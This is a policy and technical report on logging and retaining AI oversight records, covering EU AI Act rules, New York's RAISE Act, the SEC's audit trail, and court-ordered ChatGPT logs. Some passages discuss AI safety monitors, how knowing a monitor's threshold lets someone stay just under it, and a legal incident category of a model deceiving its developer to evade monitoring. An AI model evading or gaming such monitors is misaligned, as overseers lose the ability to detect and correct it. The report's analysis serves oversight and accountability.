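The AI Act requires logging for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are stand-alone systems in sensitive areas, and the National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. Others are part of products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially. It must also help the provider (the company that supplies the system) monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. The article leaves the provider to work out which events those are.

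It prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that looks for wanted people in a crowd. The log must include:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Suppose such a system scores a passer-by's face 0.91 for similarity to a suspect's, and the threshold for a match is 0.90. The four fields include neither number, so a defence lawyer couldn't tell from them how close the decision was. They also leave out the faces that didn't match. Privacy is a good reason not to store those, but without them nobody can later check for suspects the system missed.

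These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products, but didn't amend Article 12 itself. A system already on the market on the relevant date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool sold to private employers in November 2027 might therefore never have to keep a log.

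### Do an AI company's own gates and monitors count?

A developer's release gate probably falls outside Article 12. The Act generally excludes testing done before a system goes on the market, and deciding whether to release a chatbot isn't one of the high-risk uses. Stopping harmful conversations isn't one either, so the chat monitor that gave the score of 0.78 probably falls outside Article 12 too.

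A monitor could come under Article 12 as part of a high-risk system. For example, if a bank uses AI to assess credit and a monitor holds back doubtful refusals, the monitor's verdicts are evidence of when the system may present a risk. A monitor could also be high-risk itself if it is a safety component of critical infrastructure. Under the 2026 amendments, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety. A monitor that keeps an AI agent from cutting off a city's electricity might well meet that definition.

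The results of release tests for a high-risk system belong in its technical documentation, a file that the provider prepares for regulators. The file must include test logs and dated, signed test reports. This documentation is closer to a gate record than anything in Article 12, but it covers only high-risk systems.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate rules. Their developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. For the most capable models, developers who sign the code agree to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models. The report describes the evaluations and safeguards and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant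 evaluation.

Five samples from a 500-question test would show the AI Office what the questions and answers look like, but they aren't enough to recompute a score of 81 per cent. The office can ask for more. The report gives the reasons for a release, which a log of automatic decisions usually lacks, but it doesn't record each monitoring verdict after the release.

### Two unfinished standards

Article 12 is so general that providers will probably rely on technical standards to apply it. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), the international standard ISO/IEC 24970 supplies the technical basis for logging, and the European standard prEN 18229-1 connects that basis to the AI Act. If the EU formally adopts the European standard for the Act, a provider that follows it will be presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

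By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 had just gone out for comment. *AI trustworthiness framework*, from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), gives 30 May 2027 as the expected publication date for the European standard. That would leave providers of stand-alone systems about six months to adapt their software.

CEN's *Artificial intelligence* contains part of a 2025 draft of the international standard. According to the draft, a log entry can include:

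- a time
- the component or person that produced the entry
- a code for the type of event
- the data itself, such as an input or an output
- a level of severity

The draft also has an information model, a pattern for organising log data, but only as an example that companies can adapt. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the information that the draft would require in logs. The list includes error codes, failed operations, attempts to recover, times and component identifiers, but not the configuration or the threshold.

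In one of the draft's examples, a system logs an event when a value crosses a threshold. A company that logged only such events would have no entry for the chat monitor's score of 0.78.

A provider would also have to explain in the technical documentation how it chose which events to log and what the system does when the log's memory is full. These explanations would help an auditor account for gaps like those in Open Policy Agent's logs.

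The European draft comes closer to requiring logs to record the configuration. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An authority probably couldn't verify that the version matched without at least a version identifier and some record of changed settings.

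The draft has a section on events that may indicate a substantial modification, and a provider could log each threshold change there. The change to 0.80 on 2 March would then be a single entry, and a reader could use these entries to work out the threshold for every later verdict, even if the individual records didn't state it. But a modification is "substantial" only if it affects the system's legal compliance or intended purpose, so a provider might decide that a routine threshold change doesn't qualify.

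The draft also defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that doesn't happen. If providers apply that definition to monitors, a monitor's missing hourly report would count as an event to log. This would help a customer who receives no alert and can't tell whether the monitor was running.

### New York's replication duty

New York came much closer to requiring a full record of release tests. An earlier print of the RAISE bill from the New York State Senate required large developers to record the tests they used to assess their most advanced models, along with the results, in "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 still included a similar duty, according to PYMNTS, a news site.

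That duty would have covered many of the fields a gate record needs, such as the test version, prompts, harness and memory limits. It didn't require the outsider to get the same score, which would often be impossible because results can change with the hardware or by chance.

The duty never took effect. Governor Hochul signed the Act after lawmakers agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

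The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals and replaces the earlier article. The new transparency rules contain no replication duty. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The rules for large developers cover companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

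A summary could truthfully report that a model scored below the company's danger threshold, yet omit that the company ran the test three times or removed 23 faulty tasks. Readers couldn't replicate the test from such a summary.

The amended Act is more useful on thresholds. A large developer must publish a framework that describes in detail how it defines and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and how it reviews the results before releasing a model. It must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days. A change to a release threshold could then come with a public reason, which even the embedded record of the chat monitor's verdict lacked. The framework might still define the threshold in words instead of a number, and it needn't mention an everyday monitor's threshold.

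Companies may redact these published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. The grounds for redaction are broad enough to cover most test questions and monitor instructions.

A developer must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. The state's form will cover the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. An investigator would need the developer's logs to find out how the monitoring failed, but the reporting rules don't require the developer to keep them.

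The RAISE Act also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Detailed test records would help a developer prove that it had good grounds for what it published.

The earlier print of the bill required an annual audit by an outsider with access to unredacted material. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* criticises the final law for leaving outside assessment almost entirely to developers' discretion. New York's Department of Financial Services can make further rules and might ask for more detail later, but the paper doubts that the department has the expertise.

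California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the model for these changes. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that the two laws are now similar in many respects. California also requires published frameworks and summaries, allows similar redactions and has no replication duty. Its deadline for reporting most critical incidents is 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York.

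### How long companies must keep the records

The retention periods differ greatly, and the detailed logs have the shortest one:

| Rule | What the company must keep | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatic logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
| EU AI Act, Article 18 | Technical documentation of high-risk systems | Ten years after the system goes on the market |
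| EU Code of Practice | Documentation of general-purpose models, including earlier versions | Ten years after the model goes on the market |
| RAISE Act, earlier print | Test records detailed enough for replication | While the model is deployed, plus five years |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Information redacted from published documents | Five years |

Article 19 requires providers to keep logs, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers, but only for logs under their control. They must keep these logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change this period.

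The customer in the chatbot example complained a year after the conversation. Even if the Act had applied, a company that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the 3 March 2025 verdict that September. The technical documentation would still exist, but it describes the system in general and wouldn't contain the score.

Deleting entries by age causes a further problem if a company logs each threshold change only once. The entry for the change on 2 March would reach the six-month limit on 2 September and be deleted. If the threshold was still 0.80 in October, the log would contain October's verdicts but not the threshold used to reach them. The company would have to keep the latest configuration entry for as long as it keeps any verdict that depends on it.

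The EU's arrangement resembles a referenced record, with short-lived logs and longer-lived documentation. However, Article 12 doesn't require a digest that identifies which version of the documentation applied to an entry.

European regulators may also need evidence after companies have deleted their logs. The AI Office will supervise many AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can generally impose fines for up to five years after an infringement, but the minimum retention period for the logs is six months. The 2026 amendments let the office order a company to retain data, as courts can in a lawsuit, but an order can't recover data the company has already deleted.

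The draft European standard would partly close this gap. If a system could cause irreversible harm, its provider would have to keep logs until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it. For a medical system whose mistakes take three years to appear, that would mean keeping logs for at least three years.

New York's amended rule requires a company to keep information for five years only if the company redacted it from something it published. A company that blacks out the memory limit in a published test report must keep the unredacted figure, but a company that publishes only a summary with no mention of the limit doesn't have to keep the figure under this rule. Under the earlier print, a developer that deployed a model from January 2027 to January 2030 would have had to keep the full test records until January 2035.

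### When an untampered log can't answer the question

Keeping logs for longer is useful only if they contain the facts a court or regulator needs. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) argues that even a complete, untampered list of an agent's actions often lacks those facts. The argument covers yes-or-no questions about particular events, such as whether protected data left a company, but not broader judgements, such as whether a system is fair.

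Under Janssen's test, some procedure must be able to work out the right answer from the record alone in every case. No procedure can do this if two different histories would leave exactly the same record but the answer is "yes" for one and "no" for the other. This is true even if the record has a signature or a hash chain.

To answer such a question, Janssen argues, a record needs two things. It must show which legal category an event belongs to, which Janssen calls typing, and how the relevant events relate to one another. The paper gives four examples:

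| Legal question | What a simple action log shows | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the company? | The agent sent a file | Whether the file held protected data and the recipient was outside |
| Could a person have intervened? | The action ran | Who had authority to stop it, and how much time they had |
| Did an information barrier hold? | One agent read a file and another sent a message | Whether the message used information from the file |
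| Did the agent have valid authority? | The agent used a permission | Whether the permission was in scope and in force at that moment |

The second question matters because Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system and intervene. Suppose an agent deletes 400 files in nine seconds and the alert reaches the duty engineer after 40 seconds. A log that lists the deletions and the engineer's name might satisfy Article 12, but it wouldn't show that the engineer was alerted too late to stop them. Janssen doesn't claim that the Act requires any particular record format.

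The third question is a good test of the argument. Banks use information barriers to keep staff who know about a secret takeover apart from those who trade shares. In Janssen's example, one agent may read confidential deal documents and another may send messages to the trading desk. An invented log might contain:

```
10:02:11  agent A  read  deal-room/offer-price     allowed
10:04:37  agent B  send  trading-desk/message-881  allowed
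```

In one history, agent B summarised a newspaper article, and the barrier held. In another, agent A saved the secret price in a shared notes file and agent B copied it into the message. If the log doesn't cover the notes file, both histories produce these two lines. Adding the access policy wouldn't help, because it allowed both actions. A record that embeds every rule and setting could therefore be just as inconclusive.

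Janssen predicts that logging more will add little unless the log also records categories and relations. In this example, whether that is true depends on what the company adds. Thousands of extra lines on processor use, network addresses and finer timings could be the same in both histories. But if the company also logged every use of the notes file, an investigator could see that agent B had read what agent A wrote. This would show that a breach was possible but wouldn't prove one, because agent B might have ignored the notes. If the log was known to be complete and showed no shared file or other channel, it would be good evidence that the barrier had held.

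Saving the text of the message could settle the matter. If it contained an unpublished offer price of £41.50, few investigators would believe that it came from a newspaper. Janssen allows a record to show a relation in some "functionally equivalent form", which could include matching text. This makes the theory more plausible but harder to test, since any log that lets investigators answer the question might count as having recorded the relation. Janssen acknowledges that the criterion would be trivial if companies' existing records contain the necessary information.

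Janssen has designed an experiment to find out. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions from different records. The first would get only an action log, the second would also get the links between events, and the third would get the links and the legal categories as well. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about relations, the theory would be wrong or trivial. Nobody had run the experiment when Janssen published the paper.

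Of the two kinds of missing information, the legal category of the offer-price file is also easier to recover later, because an archive can hold a dated list of confidential folders that a reader can check years afterwards. The link between the file and the message is much harder to reconstruct unless software captured it at the time. A company could therefore archive the categories but record each message's sources in the entry. Even that record wouldn't detect an employee who read the price on one screen and typed it into another.

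## Stock market orders: the Consolidated Audit Trail

US regulators learned in 2010 how hard it is to link recorded events afterwards. On the afternoon of 6 May, major share indices fell about 5 per cent in five minutes and then recovered. More than 300 shares and exchange-traded funds fell by over 60 per cent, and some that had cost $30 moments earlier sold for a penny or less. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, needed nearly five months to reconstruct that day's trading. It now has access to a single database of orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

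### Reconstructing 6 May 2010

The SEC's *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012) describes the investigation. Staff wanted to know whether buyers had withdrawn before prices collapsed. To find out, they needed each share's order book, the list of offers to buy and sell waiting at each price. But shares trade on many exchanges and private venues, which kept separate records in different formats. When staff combined the existing audit trails, they couldn't remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence.

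Regulators eventually built the order books from four exchanges' own data, more than 5.3 billion records, which still covered only an estimated 90 per cent of the day's orders and trades. This was enough to show that buyers had disappeared first from the market in share index futures and then from the market in the shares themselves. Regulators had published a preliminary report after only twelve days, but they couldn't yet identify the cause (Schapiro and Gensler, 2010, *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*).

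The SEC proposed the new database on 26 May 2010, long before the reconstruction was finished. Besides responding to the crash, it wanted to catch people who manipulate prices through several brokers at once. In 2012 it adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA, the body that regulates brokers, to build the database together. They reported in July 2024 that it was fully in operation.

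### From separate reports to one order's history

Every firm that handles an order reports each step it takes, such as receiving, forwarding, changing, cancelling or executing the order. Each report gives the time, the firm, a code identifying the customer, and the terms of the order, such as the share, price, quantity and any special instructions.

The SEC first wanted each order to keep the same identifier from start to finish. It dropped this requirement after consulting the industry, so firms use their own identifiers and the CAT's operator, a FINRA subsidiary, links them in a "daisy chain". An invented order might produce these reports:

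```
09:31:04.120  broker A    received   A-551   buy 500 XYZ at 20.10
09:31:04.123  broker A    sent       A-551   to exchange B as R-8802
09:31:04.124  exchange B  received   R-8802  from broker A
09:31:04.310  exchange B  traded     R-8802  300 shares at 20.09
09:32:10.002  exchange B  cancelled  R-8802  200 shares
```

The second line connects the two identifiers, so the software can give all five events one order number. If broker A reported R-8820 by mistake, the trade would have no known customer. But exchange B also reports the handover, so the operator can detect the mismatch and ask for a correction.

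In FINRA's older system, firms didn't correct such mismatches. About 0.5 per cent of each day's events stayed unmatched in the winter of 2011–2012, and the share over a longer period was more than twice as high.

The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) sets out the present timetable. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade and learn of errors by noon. They have until 8 a.m. on the third day to send corrections, and regulators receive the corrected, linked data on the sixth. In the release, the SEC also asks what error rate, if any, it should require. The CAT received 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day, so even an error rate of 0.5 per cent would mean about 3 billion errors a day.

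### The settings behind an order

The CAT records what somebody ordered, but not the settings of the algorithm that placed the order. Those settings mattered in the flash crash of 2010. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, regulators concluded that a trader had triggered the crash by selling 75,000 futures contracts through an algorithm set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If panic raised the volume from 20,000 contracts in one minute to 60,000 in the next, the algorithm would respond by raising its offer from 1,800 contracts to 5,400.

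An investigator with a full list of those orders could work out the 9 per cent, but not whether the trader had set a minimum price, because an algorithm whose minimum hadn't yet been reached would have sent the same orders. Today's CAT wouldn't include the orders, because it covers shares and options but not futures.

Some settings do belong in the CAT, though the industry has fought over them for years. A broker can configure its connection to an exchange so that an instruction, such as "do not route" to another market, applies to every order sent through it, even though the order messages don't contain the instruction. The SEC says its rules require both the sender and the receiver to report such settings, while industry groups argue that the rules don't cover them. In January 2026 the SEC exempted all senders, partly because brokers didn't have the settings in their own records and collecting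 them would have been expensive. The receiver must still include the setting in its record of each order. The receiver's record is probably the better place for it, for the same reason that a record of what reaches an AI model's reward code is more reliable than a declared setting.

European rules come closer to recording the algorithm. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading, a regulator can ask a firm to describe its trading algorithms, their parameters and limits, and the controls on them. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires the firm to record every material change to its trading software, including:

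- when somebody made the change
- who made it
- who approved it
- what kind of change it was

Firms' reports of their trades also identify the algorithms responsible, so an investigator can go from a trade to an algorithm and then to its history of changes. This resembles a referenced record, but the rules don't require a digest to show which version was running or a reason for each change. A trader's choice of 9 per cent for a single sale might not count as a material change to the software, in which case the change history wouldn't include it.

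### What the database costs

In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year. The actual budgets have been much higher:

| Budget | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| 2025, as first approved | $248 million |
| 2025, revised in May | $228 million |
| 2025, revised in November | $188 million |
| 2026 | $156 million |

The main reason seems to be volume. The 2016 plan expected 58 billion records a day, less than a tenth of the number in 2024. Its estimated cost works out to about $3.80 per million records. Dividing the first 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events, and the 2026 budget gives about $1. These comparisons are rough because the years don't match and the plan may have counted records differently, but they suggest that recording each event became cheaper while the total bill rose.

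Options quotes grew especially fast. The public feed of options prices carried 8.8 billion quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025. Much of the saving since then has come from processing and keeping less data. The exchanges may now delete options market makers' quotes after six months and all other CAT data after three years. For older trades, investigators have to ask brokers for their own records, some of which brokers must keep for six years.

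The budgets also leave out what brokers and exchanges spend preparing their reports. The SEC asked the industry for those figures in April 2026.

Exchanges and FINRA together pay a third of the CAT's fees, buyers' brokers pay another third, and sellers' brokers pay the rest. A federal appeals court struck down an earlier funding arrangement in July 2025, and the CAT then ran on its reserves. The SEC approved the present arrangement in March 2026, but allowed the CAT to bill brokers only until March 2028. The American Securities Association (a trade group) and others challenged the new arrangement in court within days. In a separate lawsuit, investors dispute the SEC's authority to require the database.

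Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that the SEC wants to take over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations and run it with money from Congress. Firms would still report substantially the same data. The proposal would also rescind Rule 613, and comments are due by 25 January 2027. Investors might still bear the cost under public funding, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on exchanges. In practice, exchanges pass these fees on to brokers, who pass them on to customers.

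### Removing customers' names

The SEC had good reason to want customers' identities, because older audit trails named only the broker. A person who spread a scheme over five brokers looked like five unrelated sources of orders, and a broker's combined orders could look suspicious even when none of its customers had done anything wrong. The original plan therefore included names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

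Critics objected that the government was collecting private information about millions of people who weren't suspected of anything. The American Securities Association argued that this violated the constitutional right to privacy. PLANADVISER's *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups* reports warnings of "Orwellian" threats. There was also a security risk in keeping so much personal data in one place. The SEC has removed it in stages:

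| Date | What the SEC let the exchanges leave out or delete |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Individuals' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers |
| February 2025 | US individuals' names, addresses and years of birth |
| January 2026 | The same details for foreign individuals, names and addresses of companies, and customer data already collected |

The CAT now identifies customers by code. The broker's software converts the customer's Social Security number into an intermediate code, and an isolated part of the CAT converts that into the final one. Regulators can use the final code to follow one person's orders across several brokers without knowing the person's name. This method works less well for foreign customers, who may show different identity documents to different brokers and so receive several codes.

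Regulators have to ask the broker for a customer's name, usually through an older system called electronic blue sheets. Brokers generally have ten business days to reply. The Financial Information Forum, an industry group, warns that a single reply could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of unencrypted Social Security numbers. Removing names from the CAT reduced what a break-in there could expose, but it left regulators relying on a system that may protect the same data less well. FINRA is considering a replacement for blue sheets.

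### Is it worth the money?

Investigators use the CAT to look for spoofing, in which a trader places orders to mislead others and cancels them before they execute. Blue sheets can't reveal this because they contain only completed trades. The CAT is the only source that follows orders across all US stock and options markets. FINRA shut down its older audit trail in 2021 because the CAT could replace it.

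FINRA (2026) calls the CAT's role "essential" to overseeing the markets. It has an interest in the matter, since its subsidiary operates the database, but the failed attempt to combine separate records in 2010 supports its case. The SEC seems less certain. The first question in its 2026 review is which regulatory tasks the CAT is needed for, and whether other sources would be enough.

Many of the CAT's critics object more to how it is run than to its existence. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the securities industry's main trade group, blames flaws in the CAT's funding and governance for insular decisions and significant cost overruns. Brokers pay two-thirds of the fees but have no vote on how the exchanges and FINRA run the database. SIFMA supports the SEC's proposed takeover, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure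 the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

Other critics want the CAT to collect less. A group of trading firms has asked the SEC to stop requiring brokers to report orders that the exchange also reports. This would save money, but regulators would lose the second record that lets them detect a missing or mistaken report.

### Lessons for AI records

AI companies could copy the way the CAT links events. When one company's agent asks another company's service to make a payment, both companies could record the same identifier at the time of the request. An investigator could then match the two logs, even if each company used its own identifiers for everything else. Without a shared identifier, the investigator would have to guess which entries matched from their times and amounts, much as SEC staff did in 2010.

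Matching by time is easier in the stock market because firms must synchronise their clocks. If an agent's log and a monitor's log differ by two seconds, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the alert came before or after the agent deleted a file. Stock market firms also share a detailed reporting specification, whereas DES and AIREP are still proposals. Even so, the SEC says firms send data to the CAT in a range of formats, and that the operator has to use computing power to convert them. The CAT was completed twelve years after Rule 613, even though regulators could already order every firm to take part.

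Recording oversight decisions about AI systems would probably cost more per event than the CAT does. At the CAT's rate of $1 per million events, a company that makes 10 million decisions a day would pay $10 a day. The CAT can charge so little because it spreads the cost of its engineers and security over hundreds of billions of events, and because an order is much shorter than a conversation. The growth in the CAT's volume is a more useful warning, since AI agents can multiply their actions as easily as trading software multiplied its quotes.

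Replacing names with codes would also protect people less in AI records. An order to buy 500 shares at $20.10 means the same without the customer's name, but someone who tells a chatbot about their illness, employer and home town may be identifiable from the text alone.

The missing settings matter more for AI decisions than for orders, because nobody can check a monitor's verdict without the settings that produced it. Exchanges can carry out orders, and regulators can rebuild the order book, using only the orders' terms, without knowing how the traders' algorithms chose them.

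## Logs exposed and logs demanded in court: DeepSeek and OpenAI

A company that stores full conversations and settings for later checks also has to keep them from people who shouldn't read them. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database of its logs open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI kept its logs private, but a court made it hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to news publishers that were suing it.

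### DeepSeek's open database

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found the database within minutes of starting to look. They listed about 30 of DeepSeek's web addresses and searched for open ports, the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections. Two unusual ports led to the database, which anyone could open without a password.

One table held more than a million log entries, dating from 6 January 2025. They included users' chats in plain text, details of DeepSeek's internal systems, and secret keys that programs use to access a service. Wiz told DeepSeek, which promptly closed the database. Wiz doesn't say whether anybody else had found it first.

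Visitors could also control the database, so an intruder might have changed or deleted entries. The log would therefore have been poor evidence even for DeepSeek's own engineers. A hash chain might have revealed any changes, but it couldn't have stopped anyone from reading the chats.

Wiz describes engineering logs, but an oversight record that contains its inputs would hold much the same material. If the chat monitor saved each conversation with its verdict, the log would include any password a user had pasted into the chat. A company that kept full records only of flagged conversations would be collecting the most sensitive ones, such as those about suicide or crime. When a user deletes a chat, the monitor's copy remains unless the software deletes that too.

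### The order to keep deleted conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission to build AI products. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. One question in the news publishers' cases is how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and much of the evidence is in users' conversations.

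Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the disputes over evidence, refused in January 2025 to make OpenAI preserve everything. Wang asked whether the company could instead set aside the chats that users wanted deleted, or anonymize them. OpenAI didn't commit to preserving them without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for them to be deleted or a privacy law might require deletion.

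OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025 under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to hold the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep saving logs from accounts linked to websites that the publishers had listed. OpenAI complained in an October update to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that the Times still wanted it to keep user data from April to September.

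A company that promises to delete its monitoring records after 90 days can therefore be sure of keeping that promise only until somebody sues.

### Twenty million conversations

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025), the sample was random, covered December 2022 to November 2024 and left out business customers.

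OpenAI then objected to handing over the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) argued that, by the publishers' own admission, at most 0.006 per cent of the conversations, or 1,200, might be relevant. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the company offered instead to search for conversations involving the publishers. With only those results, the publishers would have had to trust OpenAI to find all the relevant conversations.

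Judge Stein upheld the order for the full sample in January 2026. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretaps, but Stein found that ChatGPT users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had recorded, because the users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily.

The court required OpenAI to remove identifying details. According to News Plaintiffs (2026), the publishers' request for penalties against OpenAI, the company's first version, in December 2025, contained over 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called it "unusable". OpenAI provided a version with fewer redactions on 22 January, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. The publishers say that it still hid some of their names and web addresses, which made their articles harder to find. Masking can likewise make a policy engine's log unusable by erasing a field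 that the rule used.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more sets of logs, one of 78 million and one of 10 million. The order, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026), also requires the parties to agree on how to protect users' privacy. The logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). OpenAI also had to hand over parts of its president's journal.

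The publishers allege that OpenAI deleted billions of conversations, some after Wang's order of May 2025, and replaced 10 per cent of the conversations chosen for the sample. They want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI replied in August that the publishers were trying to "rewrite history", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026).

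OpenAI now uses the sample in its own defence. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) reports that the company's expert found only 24 word-for-word copies of the publishers' articles in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. OpenAI needed the irrelevant conversations to calculate that rate. If the publishers are right about the deletions, though, the rate may be too low.

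In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the main issues without a trial (Axios, 2026, *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*). The central question is whether training on copyrighted text is "fair use", which needs no permission. The news publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November and had not ruled on fair use as of 11 November.

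### Personal data, trade secrets and thresholds

A full oversight record can disclose personal data about people who never used the service. If someone asks a chatbot about a brother's drinking, for example, the log contains information about the brother too. Removing names, as US regulators did with stock orders, may not be enough, and removing every identifying detail from a conversation may leave little to review. Keeping less text is safer but makes the record less informative, as when OpenAI leaves the reason blank in some of its monitoring alerts.

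Trade secrets in a record can belong to the company or to its customers. The company may want to protect the monitor's instructions and its test questions, while a customer may want to protect the invoices its agent was handling. A court can let the two sides read such material and still keep it from the public. For example, the public copy of OpenAI's September brief is redacted where it describes the Times's web traffic and how the Times uses OpenAI's models.

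Thresholds are sensitive for a different reason. A wrongdoer who knows an AI monitor's threshold could try to stay just under it. US banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some people split a large sum into smaller deposits to avoid a report. Doing so is a crime, and banks also look for suspicious patterns using rules they don't publish.

But secrecy also protects a badly chosen threshold from criticism. The government left the $10,000 limit unchanged for decades while prices rose, so banks had to report a growing number of ordinary transactions. Critics could argue for a higher limit because they knew what it was. In the chatbot complaint, a customer who can't see that the company has just raised the threshold can't object to the change.

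The case for secrecy is strongest while a threshold is in use. Once the company has replaced the monitor, publishing the old threshold reveals little. For a current threshold, the company could show it to an independent auditor and publish the monitor's error rates. If the monitor misses 12 of every 100 dangerous conversations in a test, outsiders can object without knowing the threshold.

### Why a digest may hide nothing

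A company can't keep a threshold secret by recording only its digest if the threshold has few possible values. A threshold between 0.00 and 1.00 in hundredths has only 101, so anyone with a laptop can compute all the digests in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

The guesser also has to know the number's format in the record, such as "0.8" or "0.80", but trying ten formats still takes only 1,010 guesses. A deliberately slow digest method wouldn't help much either, because the 101 guesses would take less than two minutes at one second each.

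The digest of a whole configuration is safer because someone guessing the threshold would also need the exact text of the prompt and rules. But if those leak, they can again find the threshold in at most 101 guesses. The digest of a ten-digit phone number isn't safe either, because a modern graphics card can try all 10 billion possibilities in seconds.

### Adding a random value

The usual remedy is to mix in a random value before computing the digest. If the value is 32 bytes long, there are far too many possibilities to try. The company keeps the value secret and later gives it to an approved reader along with the threshold. The reader recomputes the digest to confirm that the company hasn't substituted another number.

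The random values for one field take up 320 megabytes a day if the company keeps 10 million records a day. If it loses a random value, it can no longer prove what the threshold in that record was. A new random value for each record also makes every digest different, so a reader can't tell whether the threshold changed between 1 and 3 March. Reusing the same random value until the threshold changes would fix this, but revealing the threshold in one record would then reveal it in every record from that period.

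Abak says that companies would have to put such protected digests in an extension and shouldn't quietly put them in AIREP's standard fields, because other people's software would treat them as ordinary ones.

### Revealing only some fields

With selective disclosure, the software computes a separate protected digest for each field and signs the whole list. The company can then reveal some fields without the rest. In the chatbot complaint, the customer might receive:

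```
outcome     continue   random value 1
score       0.78       random value 2
threshold   0.80       random value 3
prompt      hidden     sha256:a6d1...
rules       hidden     sha256:39fe...
signature   covers the digests of all five fields
```

The customer recomputes the first three digests, adds the two hidden ones and checks the signature. For a record with ten fields, the digests and random values take 640 bytes, or 6.4 gigabytes a day for 10 million records. The company still chooses what to reveal and might withhold whatever hurts its case, but the customer can see that something is missing.

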